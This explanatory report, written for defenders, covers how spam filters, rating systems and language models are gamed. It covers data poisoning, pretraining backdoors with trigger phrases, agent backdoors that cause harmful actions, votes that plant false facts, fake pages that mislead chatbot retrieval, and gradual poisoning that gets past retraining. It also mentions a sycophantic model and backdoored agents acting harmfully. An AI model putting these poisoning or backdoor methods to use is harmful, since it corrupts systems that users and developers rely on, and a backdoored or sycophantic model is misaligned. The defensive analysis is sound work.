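# Gaming of learning systems: how manipulated inputs push algorithms off course, and how to prevent it

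## What it means to game a learning system

A learning system is software whose behaviour comes from data rather than hand-written rules. Spam filters, search rankings, product recommendations and language models all work this way, and much of their data comes from people who gain or lose by the results. Gaming such a system means changing the data it receives to get a better result without having the quality the system is meant to reward.

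Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reported that between late November 2017 and early 2018, spammer groups made at least four large attempts to skew the spam filter of Gmail, Google's email service, by marking masses of spam as "not spam". Bursztein, who worked on protecting Gmail, wrote that some of the most advanced groups try this regularly. The four attempts are good evidence that spammers think the method is worth the trouble, but only weak evidence that it works, because he gave no figure for how far any of them moved the filter.

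### The learning loop

A false "not spam" report is useful to a spammer because Gmail's filter learns from such reports. Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, in *The War Against Spam*, a short Google paper from 2007, described the process in outline. Its steps are much the same in any learning system:

1. Collect data. Gmail counts how much spam and how much good mail comes from each source, such as a sender's network address or domain. The counts rest partly on the filter's own verdicts and partly on users who click "Report Spam" or "Not Spam".
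2. Train. Software turns the counts into a reputation score for each source, and a separate learning program infers new rules for telling spam from good mail.
3. Act. Mail from a source with a very low reputation goes straight to the spam folder. For other mail, the score is one input among several.
4. Collect the data that the action produced. People react, or fail to react, to the mail where they find it, and the result feeds the next round.

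Fifteen years later, Kumaran (2022) confirmed in *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* that the filters still "learn from user actions". Engineers call this repeated updating "retraining", whether it happens on a schedule or continuously.

Most of the trouble arises because the system's actions affect the data it later learns from. Few people open their spam folder, so good mail sent there by mistake gets few corrections, and the mistake can persist even if nobody is manipulating the system. A spammer can also manipulate the data deliberately. Suppose, for simplicity, that a sender's reputation is the share of votes that mark its mail as good. If 400 recipients report a message as spam and nobody marks it as good, the score is 0. If 600 accounts controlled by the spammer then click "Not Spam", the score rises to 600 out of 1,000, or 0.6, and tomorrow's mail from the same address starts with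 a decent reputation.

In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider, where spammers were using bots to vote "not spam" from ordinary users' hijacked accounts. These votes let the spammers' addresses keep sending mail for longer. The researchers' detection method found 1.1 million accounts that looked compromised.

Google still relies on user reports, even though spammers abuse them. Bursztein (2016), in *In-depth analysis of the lessons we learned while protecting gmail users*, explained that users quickly notice subtle abuse, such as spam aimed at a handful of people, and that their reports make the classifiers better.

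### Gaming, honest adaptation and plain error

Many people change their behaviour because an algorithm judges them, and some of these changes are what the designer wanted. Bambauer and Zarsky (2018), in *The Algorithm Game*, define gaming as a deliberate change that alters the algorithm's estimate of a "key characteristic" without altering the characteristic itself. The key characteristic is the quality the algorithm exists to estimate, such as health or creditworthiness, which it can only measure indirectly. In their example, a health score uses data from a Fitbit, a wearable activity tracker. Taking up exercise is honest adaptation because it improves both the score and the person's health, while strapping the Fitbit to the dog and watching television is gaming.

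For email, the key characteristic is whether the recipient wants the message. A shop that stops emailing people who never asked to hear from it will get fewer complaints, and it has earned its better reputation. But outsiders can't always tell whether an action is gaming. Kumaran lists authentication among Gmail's signals, which lets a sender prove that its mail comes from the domain it names. Honest newsletters authenticate their mail, but so did the spammers whom Taylor and colleagues watched move to reputable free mail services because mail from those services passed the check. Both kinds of sender produced the same signal and differed only in whether recipients wanted their mail.

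Bambauer and Zarsky use "gaming" without blame, and their definition includes taking a cram course for a college entrance exam. They require intent, which separates gaming from error, but the two can be hard to tell apart in a system's logs. Taylor and colleagues pointed out that if fewer than half the recipients report a new kind of spam, the unreported copies can enter the training data as good mail. The filter then learns to accept the new spam, even though nobody has attacked the system. Random mistakes by many independent people tend to cancel out, but failures to report spam all make the filter more lenient, which is also what a spammer would want. A filter's growing leniency is therefore not enough to show that someone is attacking it.

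### Changing what a model has learned, or what it reads

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that a system learns the wrong thing. The false "not spam" reports are an example. Evasion means shaping a single input so that an already trained system misjudges it, without changing the system. Bursztein's 2018 post also describes a case of evasion, in which a spammer noticed that Gmail displayed only one of several duplicate attachments and filled a hidden one with the names of reputable domains, hoping to look respectable.

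Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, describe the difference between evasion and poisoning as a game. The defender chooses a learning algorithm *H*. The attacker chooses one procedure for corrupting the training data and another for corrupting the cases the trained system will label. *H* produces a function *f* from the training data, and for each new case *x*, *f* predicts a label *f(x)*, which may differ from the true label *y*. In pure evasion, the attacker can alter only *x*. In poisoning, the attacker changes *f* by corrupting the training data, so even a case nobody has tampered with may get the wrong label.

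An attacker can also poison a system in small steps over many rounds of retraining, which is called gradual poisoning or a boiling-frog attack. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) gave an early warning that a system that never stops learning lets an attacker shape each change, and that gradual attacks may be hard to detect. They did not test this experimentally.

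Someone can manipulate a chatbot's answers without changing what its language model has learned, because many chatbots fetch web pages when asked a question and build the answer from them, a process engineers call retrieval. The BBC journalist Thomas Germain put up a page on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place, based on a contest that never happened. He said in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours. That is far too fast for training, so the change was in the material the models fetched, and their learned behaviour stayed the same.

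If a false page affects answers through retrieval, removing it from the web or the search index can correct the next answer. If the page was used in training, its influence can remain after the page is gone, until someone trains a new version. Even with retrieval, deleting one page may not be enough, because other pages may have repeated the claim. A rival at Business Insider published a page awarding the hot-dog title to herself, but it did not displace Germain. He thinks the main reason was that his BBC article and a few blog posts had repeated his claim by then, although the BBC article said it was false.

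Hot-dog eating among journalists is also a very easy subject, since almost nobody else had written about it. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes a broader test in which researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools tend to cite. Four tools cited it within a week, but the tools mostly did not pick up the researchers' other topics.

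*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists data poisoning, evasion and indirect prompt injection as separate attacks. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read while working for somebody else. Germain's page closely resembles this attack but isn't an instance of it, because the page contained false statements and no instructions.

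### Three properties of an attack

In 2006, Barreno and colleagues proposed a classification of attacks, which Huang and colleagues later extended. The 2025 government document still uses much of its vocabulary. The classification sorts attacks by three properties.

One is influence, or whether the attacker affects training. In the papers, attacks that do are "causative" and the rest are "exploratory", because an attacker who can't change the system often has to probe it to find out what gets through. If a shop's ranking learns from ratings, a seller whose friends leave five-star ratings is mounting a causative attack. Misspelling a telltale word in spam is an exploratory attack.

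Attacks also differ in the kind of error they cause. The system either lets bad items through (false negatives, which the papers call an integrity violation) or blocks good ones (false positives, an availability violation). Spam in the inbox is a familiar example of the first. As an example of the second, Huang and colleagues imagined an unscrupulous business owner who trains a filter against a competitor, so that customers' orders never arrive. Bursztein saw something similar with app ratings in 2017, when users of the 4chan message board left thousands of one-star ratings to sink the CNN app in the Apple and Google app stores. Spammers can also profit from blocked mail. If a filter throws out enough legitimate messages, its owner may switch it off, letting all the spam through.

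Which error is worse depends on the product. Bursztein wrote in 2016 that Gmail regards hiding a good message as worse than showing a bad one, because a user can dismiss spam with a swipe but may never find a message in the spam folder. For suspicious logins Google leans the other way, since letting an intruder in costs far more than asking the real owner an extra question. (Huang and colleagues added a further kind of harm, the extraction of private information from a system's answers, which lies outside gaming as defined here.)

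The remaining property is specificity, which ranges from a single target to everything the system judges. The campaign against CNN's app had one target. An attacker who wants a filter to misjudge mail in general is near the other end of the range, as in one of the experiments that Huang and colleagues ran on a filter called SpamBayes. Specificity matters to a defender because averages hide narrow attacks. A filter that blocks one company's mail and handles everything else correctly will still have excellent overall accuracy.

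Under this scheme, the Gmail attempts were causative and aimed to let bad mail through. How narrowly they were targeted is uncertain, but spammers presumably cared more about their own campaigns than about spam in general.

### Who games, and why

People mostly game learning systems for money. Spammers want their mail delivered. Sellers want to promote their products and push down their rivals', and Bursztein reproduced a black-market post discussing how to "use Google" to take out a competitor. Site owners want visitors, and Germain found companies publishing lists of the best firms in their trade, with themselves at the top, so that chatbots would pick them up. Developers of third-party apps depend on the rankings and feeds of another company's platform, so they have a reason to inflate whatever the platform counts. AI developers are in a similar position with public leaderboards, some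 of which rank models by visitors' votes.

Political groups are harder to observe. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, from December 2025, studied them indirectly through the market for fake accounts (also called Sybil accounts), which one party runs to look like many independent people. The researchers tracked the price of the text-message verification needed to open an account. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, that price rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. They found no link between prices and elections for platforms such as Facebook, where an account registered in one country can post about another. The researchers interpreted the rise as demand from influence campaigns, which is plausible, but price data don't show what the buyers did with the accounts.

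Protesters may game a system without seeking anything for themselves. Bambauer and Zarsky recount how more than a million Facebook users checked in at Standing Rock, the site of a pipeline protest, when a rumour spread that police were using check-ins to identify the people there. The false check-ins made the data useless for that purpose.

The person who benefits from manipulation is not necessarily the one who carried it out. Bursztein's team saw many cases of attackers inflating the popularity of legitimate content, either to cover their tracks or to get an innocent user punished.

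### What one unit of influence costs

A defender should first draw up a table of entry points, the places where an outsider's action becomes data. For each one, the table should list how much effort or money it takes to add a single input, such as a report, link or click, and who can check that input. Entry points that are easy or inexpensive to influence and hard to check deserve attention first.

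The cost of manipulation often starts with the cost of an account. RIPE 64's *Abuse At Scale*, a set of slides on Gmail from a 2012 meeting of network operators, put phone-verified accounts at $120 to $150 per thousand, or 12 to 15 cents each, and said this was high enough to make bulk spam uneconomic. It may not be high enough to stop false voting, which, according to Ramachandran and colleagues, the detection methods of the time missed. In the Cambridge data for the year to July 2025, verifying an account cost an average of 12 cents for Amazon and 10 cents for X. Prices varied more by country, with averages across platforms of $4.93 in Japan, $0.26 in the United States and $0.08 in Russia. Quality also varied. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one big supplier's verifications worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%.

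An account can act more than once, so a vote can cost less than the account that casts it. If a 15-cent account casts 50 votes before the platform closes it, each vote costs 0.3 cents. If the platform counts only one in ten, each counted vote costs 3 cents. Social media engagement is also sold ready-made. The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index cites a 2022/2023 study in which €10 bought 90,000 views, 10,000 likes or 200 comments.

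How well anyone can check spam reports depends on which records they hold. A mail provider knows which account reported which message, and Zheleva, Kolcz and Getoor (2008) designed a filter that used this to score how far to trust each reporter. Others have less information. Google shows an organisation's administrators how many messages their users marked as spam, phishing or not spam. Senders see even less. Twilio's *Google Feedback Loop (Spam Complaints)* explains that Gmail supplies only anonymous, aggregate complaint data, so a business whose rival was filing false complaints would see the total rise but could not tell who was responsible.

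Published text is unusual in that anyone can inspect it, yet it is hard to police. Germain's page took about 20 minutes, according to Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything*. In May 2026 Google clarified that its spam policies cover AI answers in Search. But Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, pointed to a Cornell Tech paper on why such a rule is hard to enforce at the source.

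The prices below come from different years and markets, so they are only reliable to an order of magnitude. Entries without a named source are general reasoning, and a defender should replace them with local figures.

| Entry point | What one unit costs | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Labels and reports (one "spam" or "not spam" click) | A fraction of an account, at 12 to 15 cents per Gmail account in the 2012 slides from RIPE 64; no purchase at all for someone who already controls hijacked accounts | The mail provider, account by account; administrators see counts, and senders see anonymous totals |
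| Links (one link to a page) | Minutes of work on a site the gamer owns; elsewhere, whatever the site's owner charges | Anyone can see the link; only the parties know whether money changed hands, and only the search engine knows how much the link counts |
| Ratings (one star rating or review) | A fraction of an account, at about 12 cents per Amazon verification in the University of Cambridge data, plus the product's price if the shop requires a purchase | Anyone can read a public review; only the platform can match it to a purchase, a device and the account's history |
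| Clicks (one click or view) | About a hundredth of a euro cent per fake view, from the figures in the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index | The platform alone, from its logs |
| Votes (one like or upvote) | About a tenth of a euro cent per fake like, from the same index | The public usually sees a total; the platform sees which accounts voted |
| Published text (one web page) | About 20 minutes of writing, in the case Gizmodo described | Anyone can read the page; only the AI developer knows whether it entered training, and users can trace a fetched page only if the answer links to it |

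## Estimating how much bad data it takes to change a model

The cost of an attack depends on the price of each false input and the number needed to change what the system learns. Suppose honest users cast a million votes on a chatbot's answers, and each false vote costs 15 cents, the upper price of a phone-verified Gmail account in the RIPE 64 slides. If the attacker needs a tenth of all votes, the attack takes about 111,000 false votes and costs nearly $17,000. If 200 false votes are enough regardless of the number of honest votes, it costs $30.

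The amount of bad data it takes to change a model depends on the system and on what the attacker wants from it. In experiments on a spam filter, on the initial training of language models, and on models tuned with users' votes, a small share of bad data could change what the system learned, apparently because most of the honest data was unrelated to the attacker's target.

### A spam filter that counted words

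SpamBayes was a free email filter with more than 700,000 downloads when Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, showed in 2008 how to make it useless. It is old technology, but its arithmetic is simple enough to follow by hand. The filter gave every word a score from 0 (typical of legitimate mail) to 1 (typical of spam). Written with proportions, the formula is:

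*P(w)* = *s* / (*s* + *h*)

Here *s* is the fraction of spam training messages that contain the word *w*, and *h* is the fraction of legitimate ones that do. A word equally common in both gets 0.5.

In this example, a spam filter's training set contains 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages. An attacker sends 101 more messages, about 1% of the new total, each containing both of the words below. The filter's owner correctly labels them as spam.

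| | Rare word | Common word |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate messages containing it | 10 of 5,000 (0.2%) | 2,000 of 5,000 (40%) |
| Spam containing it before the attack | 0 of 5,000 | 500 of 5,000 (10%) |
| Score before | 0 | 0.20 |
| Spam containing it after the attack | 101 of 5,101 (2.0%) | 601 of 5,101 (11.8%) |
| Score after | 0.91 | 0.23 |

The attack adds roughly two percentage points to the share of spam messages containing each word. That is small compared with the 40% of legitimate messages that contain the common word, but about ten times the 0.2% that contain the rare one. Raising the rare word's spam score to a neutral 0.5 would take about 10 attack messages, while the common word would need about 2,500.

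SpamBayes did have a safeguard for words it had little evidence about. It blended the raw score with a neutral starting value, and gave the raw score more weight the more often the word had appeared:

*f(w)* = (*k* · *x* + *n* · *P(w)*) / (*k* + *n*)

In this formula, *n* is the number of training messages containing the word, *x* is the starting value and *k* is the weight on it. With illustrative values of *x* = 0.5 and *k* = 1, the rare word still goes from 0.05 to 0.90. The safeguard fails because the attacker adds evidence, raising the word's count from 10 to 111, so the blended score depends almost entirely on the raw score.

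SpamBayes judged a message by combining the scores of up to 150 of its words, choosing those furthest from 0.5. By default, a combined score of 0.15 or less meant legitimate, a score above 0.9 meant spam, and anything between was "unsure". Ordinary mail contains many individually rare words, such as surnames, product names and place names. The attack turned these words from strong evidence that a message was legitimate into strong evidence that it was spam.

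Nelson and colleagues described a dictionary attack, in which the attacker knows only the language of the victim's mail and fills each message with as many words as possible. One version used an English dictionary of 98,568 words. Another used the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups, and did more damage because it included the slang and misspellings people use. The researchers trained the filter on 10,000 real messages, half of them spam. When they added 101 attack messages built from the Usenet list, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail, and they judged that most users would then be better off without it.

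The 1% figure understates the attacker's share of the training data because, as the authors note, an attack message was hundreds of times longer than an ordinary one. At 204 attack messages, or 2% of the total, the Usenet version carried about 6.4 times as many words as the whole original training set, and the dictionary version 7 times as many. The attacker therefore controlled about 86% of the words. This share is more relevant than the share of messages because the filter learned from words, and a limit on message length would have weakened this form of the attack considerably.

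A focused attack needs far less text. Nelson and colleagues imagined a contractor who sends a customer spam containing a rival's name, products and employees so that the customer never sees the rival's bid. They tested this on an inbox of 5,000 messages, with 20 randomly chosen legitimate messages as targets. When the attacker sent 300 messages (6% of the inbox, although the paper gives 16%) and correctly guessed only 30% of a target's words, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the targets. With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

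Wrong guesses weaken this attack only a little. The spam scores of words in the attack messages rise a lot, for the reason shown in the table, while the scores of words the attacker failed to guess fall slightly because more spam now lacks them. Adding 300 attack messages to 2,500 spam messages cuts the fraction of spam containing a missed word by about a tenth, and the gains outweigh such losses. The focused attack also got past the authors' defence, RONI, which checks each message's effect on the filter before training.

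Filters have changed since 2008, but they can still have this weakness. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) poisoned 1% of the training data for a classifier that screens requests to a chatbot. The classifier then blocked 98% of harmless questions about professional law.

### Pretraining: 250 documents at every size tested

A large language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the public web. Researchers used to describe the amount of poisoned text at this stage as a percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. This made large models look safe, because poisoning 0.1% of a 260-billion-token training set would take 260 million tokens, or around 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment below.

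In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the percentage of poisoned data was the right measure. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

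They planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model wrote normal text until the trigger appeared and gibberish after it. The researchers measured this with perplexity, roughly how unpredictable each token of a text is, and treated a rise of 50 as a visible breakdown.

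The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model, and 0.0035% for the smallest model when it was trained on its standard amount of text. The result was about the same even though the share differed by a factor of more than 20.

Further experiments also suggested that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data. The team resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a point partway through its original training, and planted a different behaviour, switching from English to German after the trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success still tracked the number of poisoned examples the model had processed. They also tested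 poisoning Pythia early, midway and at the end of its training. Each version needed about the same number of poisoned examples, even though the last had already processed four times as much clean text as the first. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a purpose. The team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests, and raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on success.

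There is a fairly simple explanation, although the experiments don't prove it. Training changes a model in many small steps, each making the current examples a little more probable. All 250 poisoned documents change the model in the same direction. A clean document could counteract them only if it contained the trigger followed by sensible text, and practically none did, because the trigger was a string that nobody writes. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

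The SpamBayes formula has the same property. If a word appears in no legitimate message, *h* is 0 and *P(w)* is 1, so the blended score becomes (*k* · *x* + *n*) / (*k* + *n*). This score varies with the count *n* but not with the size of the training set. With the constants used above, five attack messages give such a word a score of 0.92, whether the filter has trained on ten thousand messages or ten million.

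### What later work does to the number 250

The figure of 250 is for making a model produce gibberish after a strange phrase. This is among the simplest behaviours to teach a model, and of little use to someone who wants to sell a product or spread a claim. In Souly and colleagues' tests, the behaviours planted in pretraining also did not survive post-training, the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. Further pretraining on clean text weakened the German backdoor too, though slowly.

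Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor more useful to an attacker, one that makes an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer) take a harmful action. This behaviour did survive clean post-training, and it was stronger in larger models, up to 4 billion parameters, the largest size they tested. But it took far more data. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times Souly and colleagues' number, the agent took the harmful action on only 1.4% of test prompts, even though it had 32 attempts at each prompt and one harmful action was enough to count. With 200 times as much poison, the figure was 20%. The 1.4% result comes from a single training run, so the exact percentage means little, but the backdoor was clearly far weaker than the gibberish one.

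A published document may also not reach a training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often comments planted on other people's web pages would do so. The researchers added comments to stored copies of pages, without posting anything online, and ran the results through the filters of one openly documented training set. Of the pages they sampled, 3.4% had comments. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages carrying those passed the language and quality filters. Multiplied together, these rates give 0.13%, so getting 250 poisoned documents into the training set would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages. The paper gives a range of 100,000 to 1 million.

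Most of the losses, however, come from the first step, which an attacker can avoid by ignoring pages without comments. On the same figures, the attacker would then need to post about 6,300 comments. Site owners' defences against bots would raise that number, but Graf and colleagues did not measure them. Other developers' filters may also be stricter or looser.

They then tested the effect of such comments by training small models on text that favoured one brand over another, such as Citroën over Renault. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the promoted brand 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. The difference fell to 2.6 points after instruction tuning, a form of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. In the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, it fell less, from 18.6 points to 7.4.

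The surviving effect grew with model size in one study and shrank in the other. The two teams planted different things, measured them differently and used models much smaller than commercial ones. Neither result is a good basis for telling a defender whether a large model is safer than a small one.

### Votes on a chatbot's own answers

Chatbots also learn from their users. In preference tuning, developers adjust a model to give more answers like those people rated well and fewer like those they rated badly. Some ratings come from paid workers, and others come from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each answer. This kind of user feedback drew attention in 2025, when OpenAI cited it in explaining why its GPT-4o model had become sycophantic.

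*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that thumbs-up votes are enough for a user to plant a false fact in a model, at least under test conditions. The user writes the question and casts the vote, but the model writes the answer, so the vote can only strengthen something the model already produces.

Most of their experiments used a tuning method called KTO, which works with single up or down votes. Training lowers a quantity called the loss, averaged over all the votes. For one vote it is:

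loss = 1 − σ( *f* · *β* · [ *r(x, y)* − *z(x)* ] )

The symbols have these meanings:

- *x* is the prompt, *y* is the model's answer, and *f* is the vote, +1 for up and −1 for down.
- *r(x, y)* is the logarithm of π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*), where π is the probability of the answer in the model under training and π_ref is its probability in a frozen copy from before tuning. It is 0 at the start and rises as the answer becomes more probable.
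- *z(x)* is the average of *r* over the model's own answers to the prompt, so it measures how far the model has drifted overall.
- *β* sets how strongly these changes count, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1 and turns 0 into 0.5.

Before training, *r* and *z* are both 0, so the loss is 0.5. For simplicity, this example sets *β* to 1 and ignores *z*. If training doubles the probability of an upvoted answer, *r* becomes 0.69 and the loss falls to 0.33. Halving the probability of a downvoted answer also lowers the loss to 0.33. The formula doesn't include whether the answer is true, who voted or why, so an upvote makes a false answer more probable just as it would a true one.

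The attacker still needs the model to write the false sentence. Hillel and colleagues used prompts that made the model choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and then upvoted the false one whenever it appeared. A roughly even chance works best for the attacker, because there is nothing to upvote if the model never produces the falsehood, and its probability in that setting can't rise if the model always does. The change must then carry over from this odd prompt to a plain question about the same subject. It can do so because the model uses the same parameters to answer both, and in the experiments it carried over better when the attacker also put the plain question into the prompt.

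The standard experiment used models with 7 billion parameters and 2,000 training examples, 200 of which (10%) were poisoned. The rest were ordinary ratings from a public collection. To set an upper limit, the researchers first wrote the poisoned examples directly into the training data, which no ordinary user can do. The table's first row gives those results, which do not measure how much a user could change a model with a thumbs-up button.

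| Attacker's access | What the attacker planted | False option chosen in multiple choice | False content in open answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access to the training data | False facts | 97% | 93% |
| Prompts and votes only | A made-up animal | 51%, or 65% with the plain question added (5% before) | No lasting effect in the standard experiment |
| Prompts and votes only | False financial news | 80.7% (34% before) | No lasting effect in the standard experiment |
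| Prompts and votes only | Insecure programming habits | 53% | 60% |

The last two columns differ sharply when an ordinary user tries to plant a fact. The model often picked the false statement when it had to choose between two, but it went back to its original answer when asked an open question, even with 40% of 5,000 examples poisoned. When the researchers poisoned half of 10,000 examples, the false content began to show in open answers, appearing in 16% of them. Insecure code was the exception. According to the paper, this is because the model already knew both the safe and the unsafe way to write the code, so the votes only had to make the unsafe way more likely, which is easier than adding a new fact that contradicts what the model has learned.

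The paper repeats the animal experiment with DPO, another common method, which learns from pairs of answers. It describes the effect as comparable, but it reports 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open answers, which is a good deal weaker.

These experiments differ greatly from a commercial pipeline. One campaign supplied a tenth of all the feedback, while a popular chatbot has many millions of users. A provider may also throw out suspicious votes, sample only some of them, or mix them with ratings from paid staff, and Hillel and colleagues could not test such safeguards. They did try the prompting step on GPT-5, a commercial model, which produced the planted statement 43% of the time, close to the 50% they wanted. That step therefore works on a stronger model, but nobody trained GPT-5 on the resulting votes.

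However, a large honest majority may protect a provider less than expected. In the financial news experiment, the researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 ordinary ones, so about 1% were poisoned, and the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poison. Their explanation resembles the one for pretraining: the poisoned votes all push the model in the same direction, and ordinary votes about recipes or essays don't push it back. This was also a multiple-choice result, so it shows that dilution did little, but not that a hundred votes would change what users read.

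### Why multiple-choice results mislead

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false statements about capital cities, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each targeted country. In a direct comparison between the true capital and the false one, the models gave the false one the higher probability in 95.8% to 100% of cases.

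The researchers then tested a decision that depended on the planted fact. The model answered seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the capital was among four named cities, and a fixed rule used the answers to pick one of eight cards. The false capital came up only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with models trained on the same number of true statements. A defender who relied only on the direct test would have greatly overestimated how often the planted fact decided the outcome.

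The direct test can also miss damage. In the smallest model, after 500 false statements per country, 63 games switched from the true capital to the false one, and 26 of those involved countries for which the model still passed the direct test. The false statements had moved the probabilities most of the way toward the false capital, but not far enough to change the direct test's result. Overall accuracy also fell, sometimes by much more than the switches to false capitals explain, because a mixture of true and false answers could lead the rule to a third city.

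*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar gap in preference tuning. With 10% of the preference pairs poisoned, two models produced the planted behaviour in only 30% and 7% of tests, and the learned preference carried over only partly to the answers they wrote.

### When the share still matters, and when clean data backfire

The poisoned share of the training data can still matter. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) describes general damage, meaning how much worse a model becomes at predicting ordinary clean text, as a function of that share. This makes sense because an attacker who wants to degrade everything has to compete with all the honest data, whereas one with a narrow target competes only with the honest data near it.

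The rare word from the SpamBayes example shows the difference. Its score after the attack was 0.91. If the amount of clean mail doubles but none of the new messages contain the word, the score stays at 0.91. If the clean mail doubles and the word appears in 20 legitimate messages instead of 10, the score falls to 0.83. The attacker's share of the training set is the same in both cases, so the drop comes only from the added legitimate messages containing the word.

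With language models, even closely related clean data can fail to help, and may do harm. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asked for the name of a bird and got one that had gone out of use since the 1830s. They then asked the model general questions. When the user was Michael, 8.1% of its answers sounded as if they came from the 19th century. Next they added 20,000 clean examples in which users with other names asked the same thing and got bird names still in use. The rate for Michael rose to 71.9%, while other users rarely got such answers. (An AI model did the judging, and the authors found it lenient.)

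Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone leave the cause ambiguous. The old-fashioned answers might go with questions about birds or with the name Michael, and training tends to settle on the birds. The clean examples rule the birds out, which leaves Michael. They offer a simple formula for the strength *L* of the planted behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 1:

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* · *n*꜀))

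Here *n*ₚ is the number of poisoned examples, *n*꜀ is the number of clean ones, and *q* measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. With the paper's illustrative values, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an *L* of 0.03. Adding 5,000 closely matched clean examples raises *L* to 0.63, and no amount of clean data raises it above 0.77. This limit depends on the number of poisoned examples, and falls to 0.06 when there are only 100. Adding unrelated clean data (*q* = 0) does not change *L*.

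Clarke and colleagues call this a simplified hypothesis, and they tested it mainly by fine-tuning two small models on poison they had designed themselves. It also doesn't cover every case. Their review of earlier work includes experiments in which clean data did weaken the poison. In one, a backdoor meant to work on any request failed when less than about 5% of the preference data was poisoned. But their result is enough to show that a suspicious batch shouldn't be approved just because a model trained on that batch alone appears normal.

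### What a defender should estimate

A defender can start by estimating how many inputs one outsider could get into the next training set. The cost table in the previous section gives the price of each attempt, and filter logs show the proportion that gets through. Graf and colleagues' calculation is a good model for this, as long as the defender leaves out any losses that an attacker can avoid. A simple backdoor took 250 documents, but comparing the estimate with that figure is of limited use, because results vary between attacks. A harmful action by an agent barely appeared at 2,500, and 200 votes changed multiple-choice answers but not open answers about facts.

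The share of bad data is still worth calculating in more than one unit, especially the unit the learning program counts. Nelson and colleagues' attacker had 2% of the messages but 86% of the words. In a rating system, a similar campaign might hold a small share of the accounts and a large share of the votes.

The third estimate is how little honest data there is near each likely target, which overall statistics hide. Suppose a shop retrains its support chatbot every month on 400,000 votes, of which 60 concern whether a cleaning product is safe around pets. An attacker's 200 votes would be 0.05% of the total but 77% of the votes on that question. Topics with this little data are easy to find, and include new products, small firms, people with uncommon names, and local events. Graf and colleagues point out that languages with little text on the web may also be easier to saturate.

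For the most important targets, a defender can replace these estimates with a measurement. The defender can invent a harmless false fact, plant 10, 100 and 1,000 examples of it in separate copies of the training data, and train a test version on each, with the usual clean data included. The defender then tests each version with multiple-choice and open questions, and checks the decisions that depend on the fact. A single round of training won't show what a patient attacker could do over many rounds of retraining, but it lets the defender estimate what an attack would cost. If 100 examples are enough for the model to learn the fact, each submission costs an outsider 15 cents, and one in ten gets past the filters, then changing that answer takes about 1,000 submissions and costs about $150.

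## Checking whether slow manipulation can get past retraining

An attacker who can submit data before each retraining can use gradual poisoning, which isn't possible in a single round of training. Many systems reject abnormal-looking data before learning from it, and they learn what counts as normal from the data they accepted earlier. An attacker can submit data at the edge of what the system accepts, wait for retraining to move that edge, and then submit data slightly further out. Every batch passes the check in force at the time, even though the last batch would have failed the first check.

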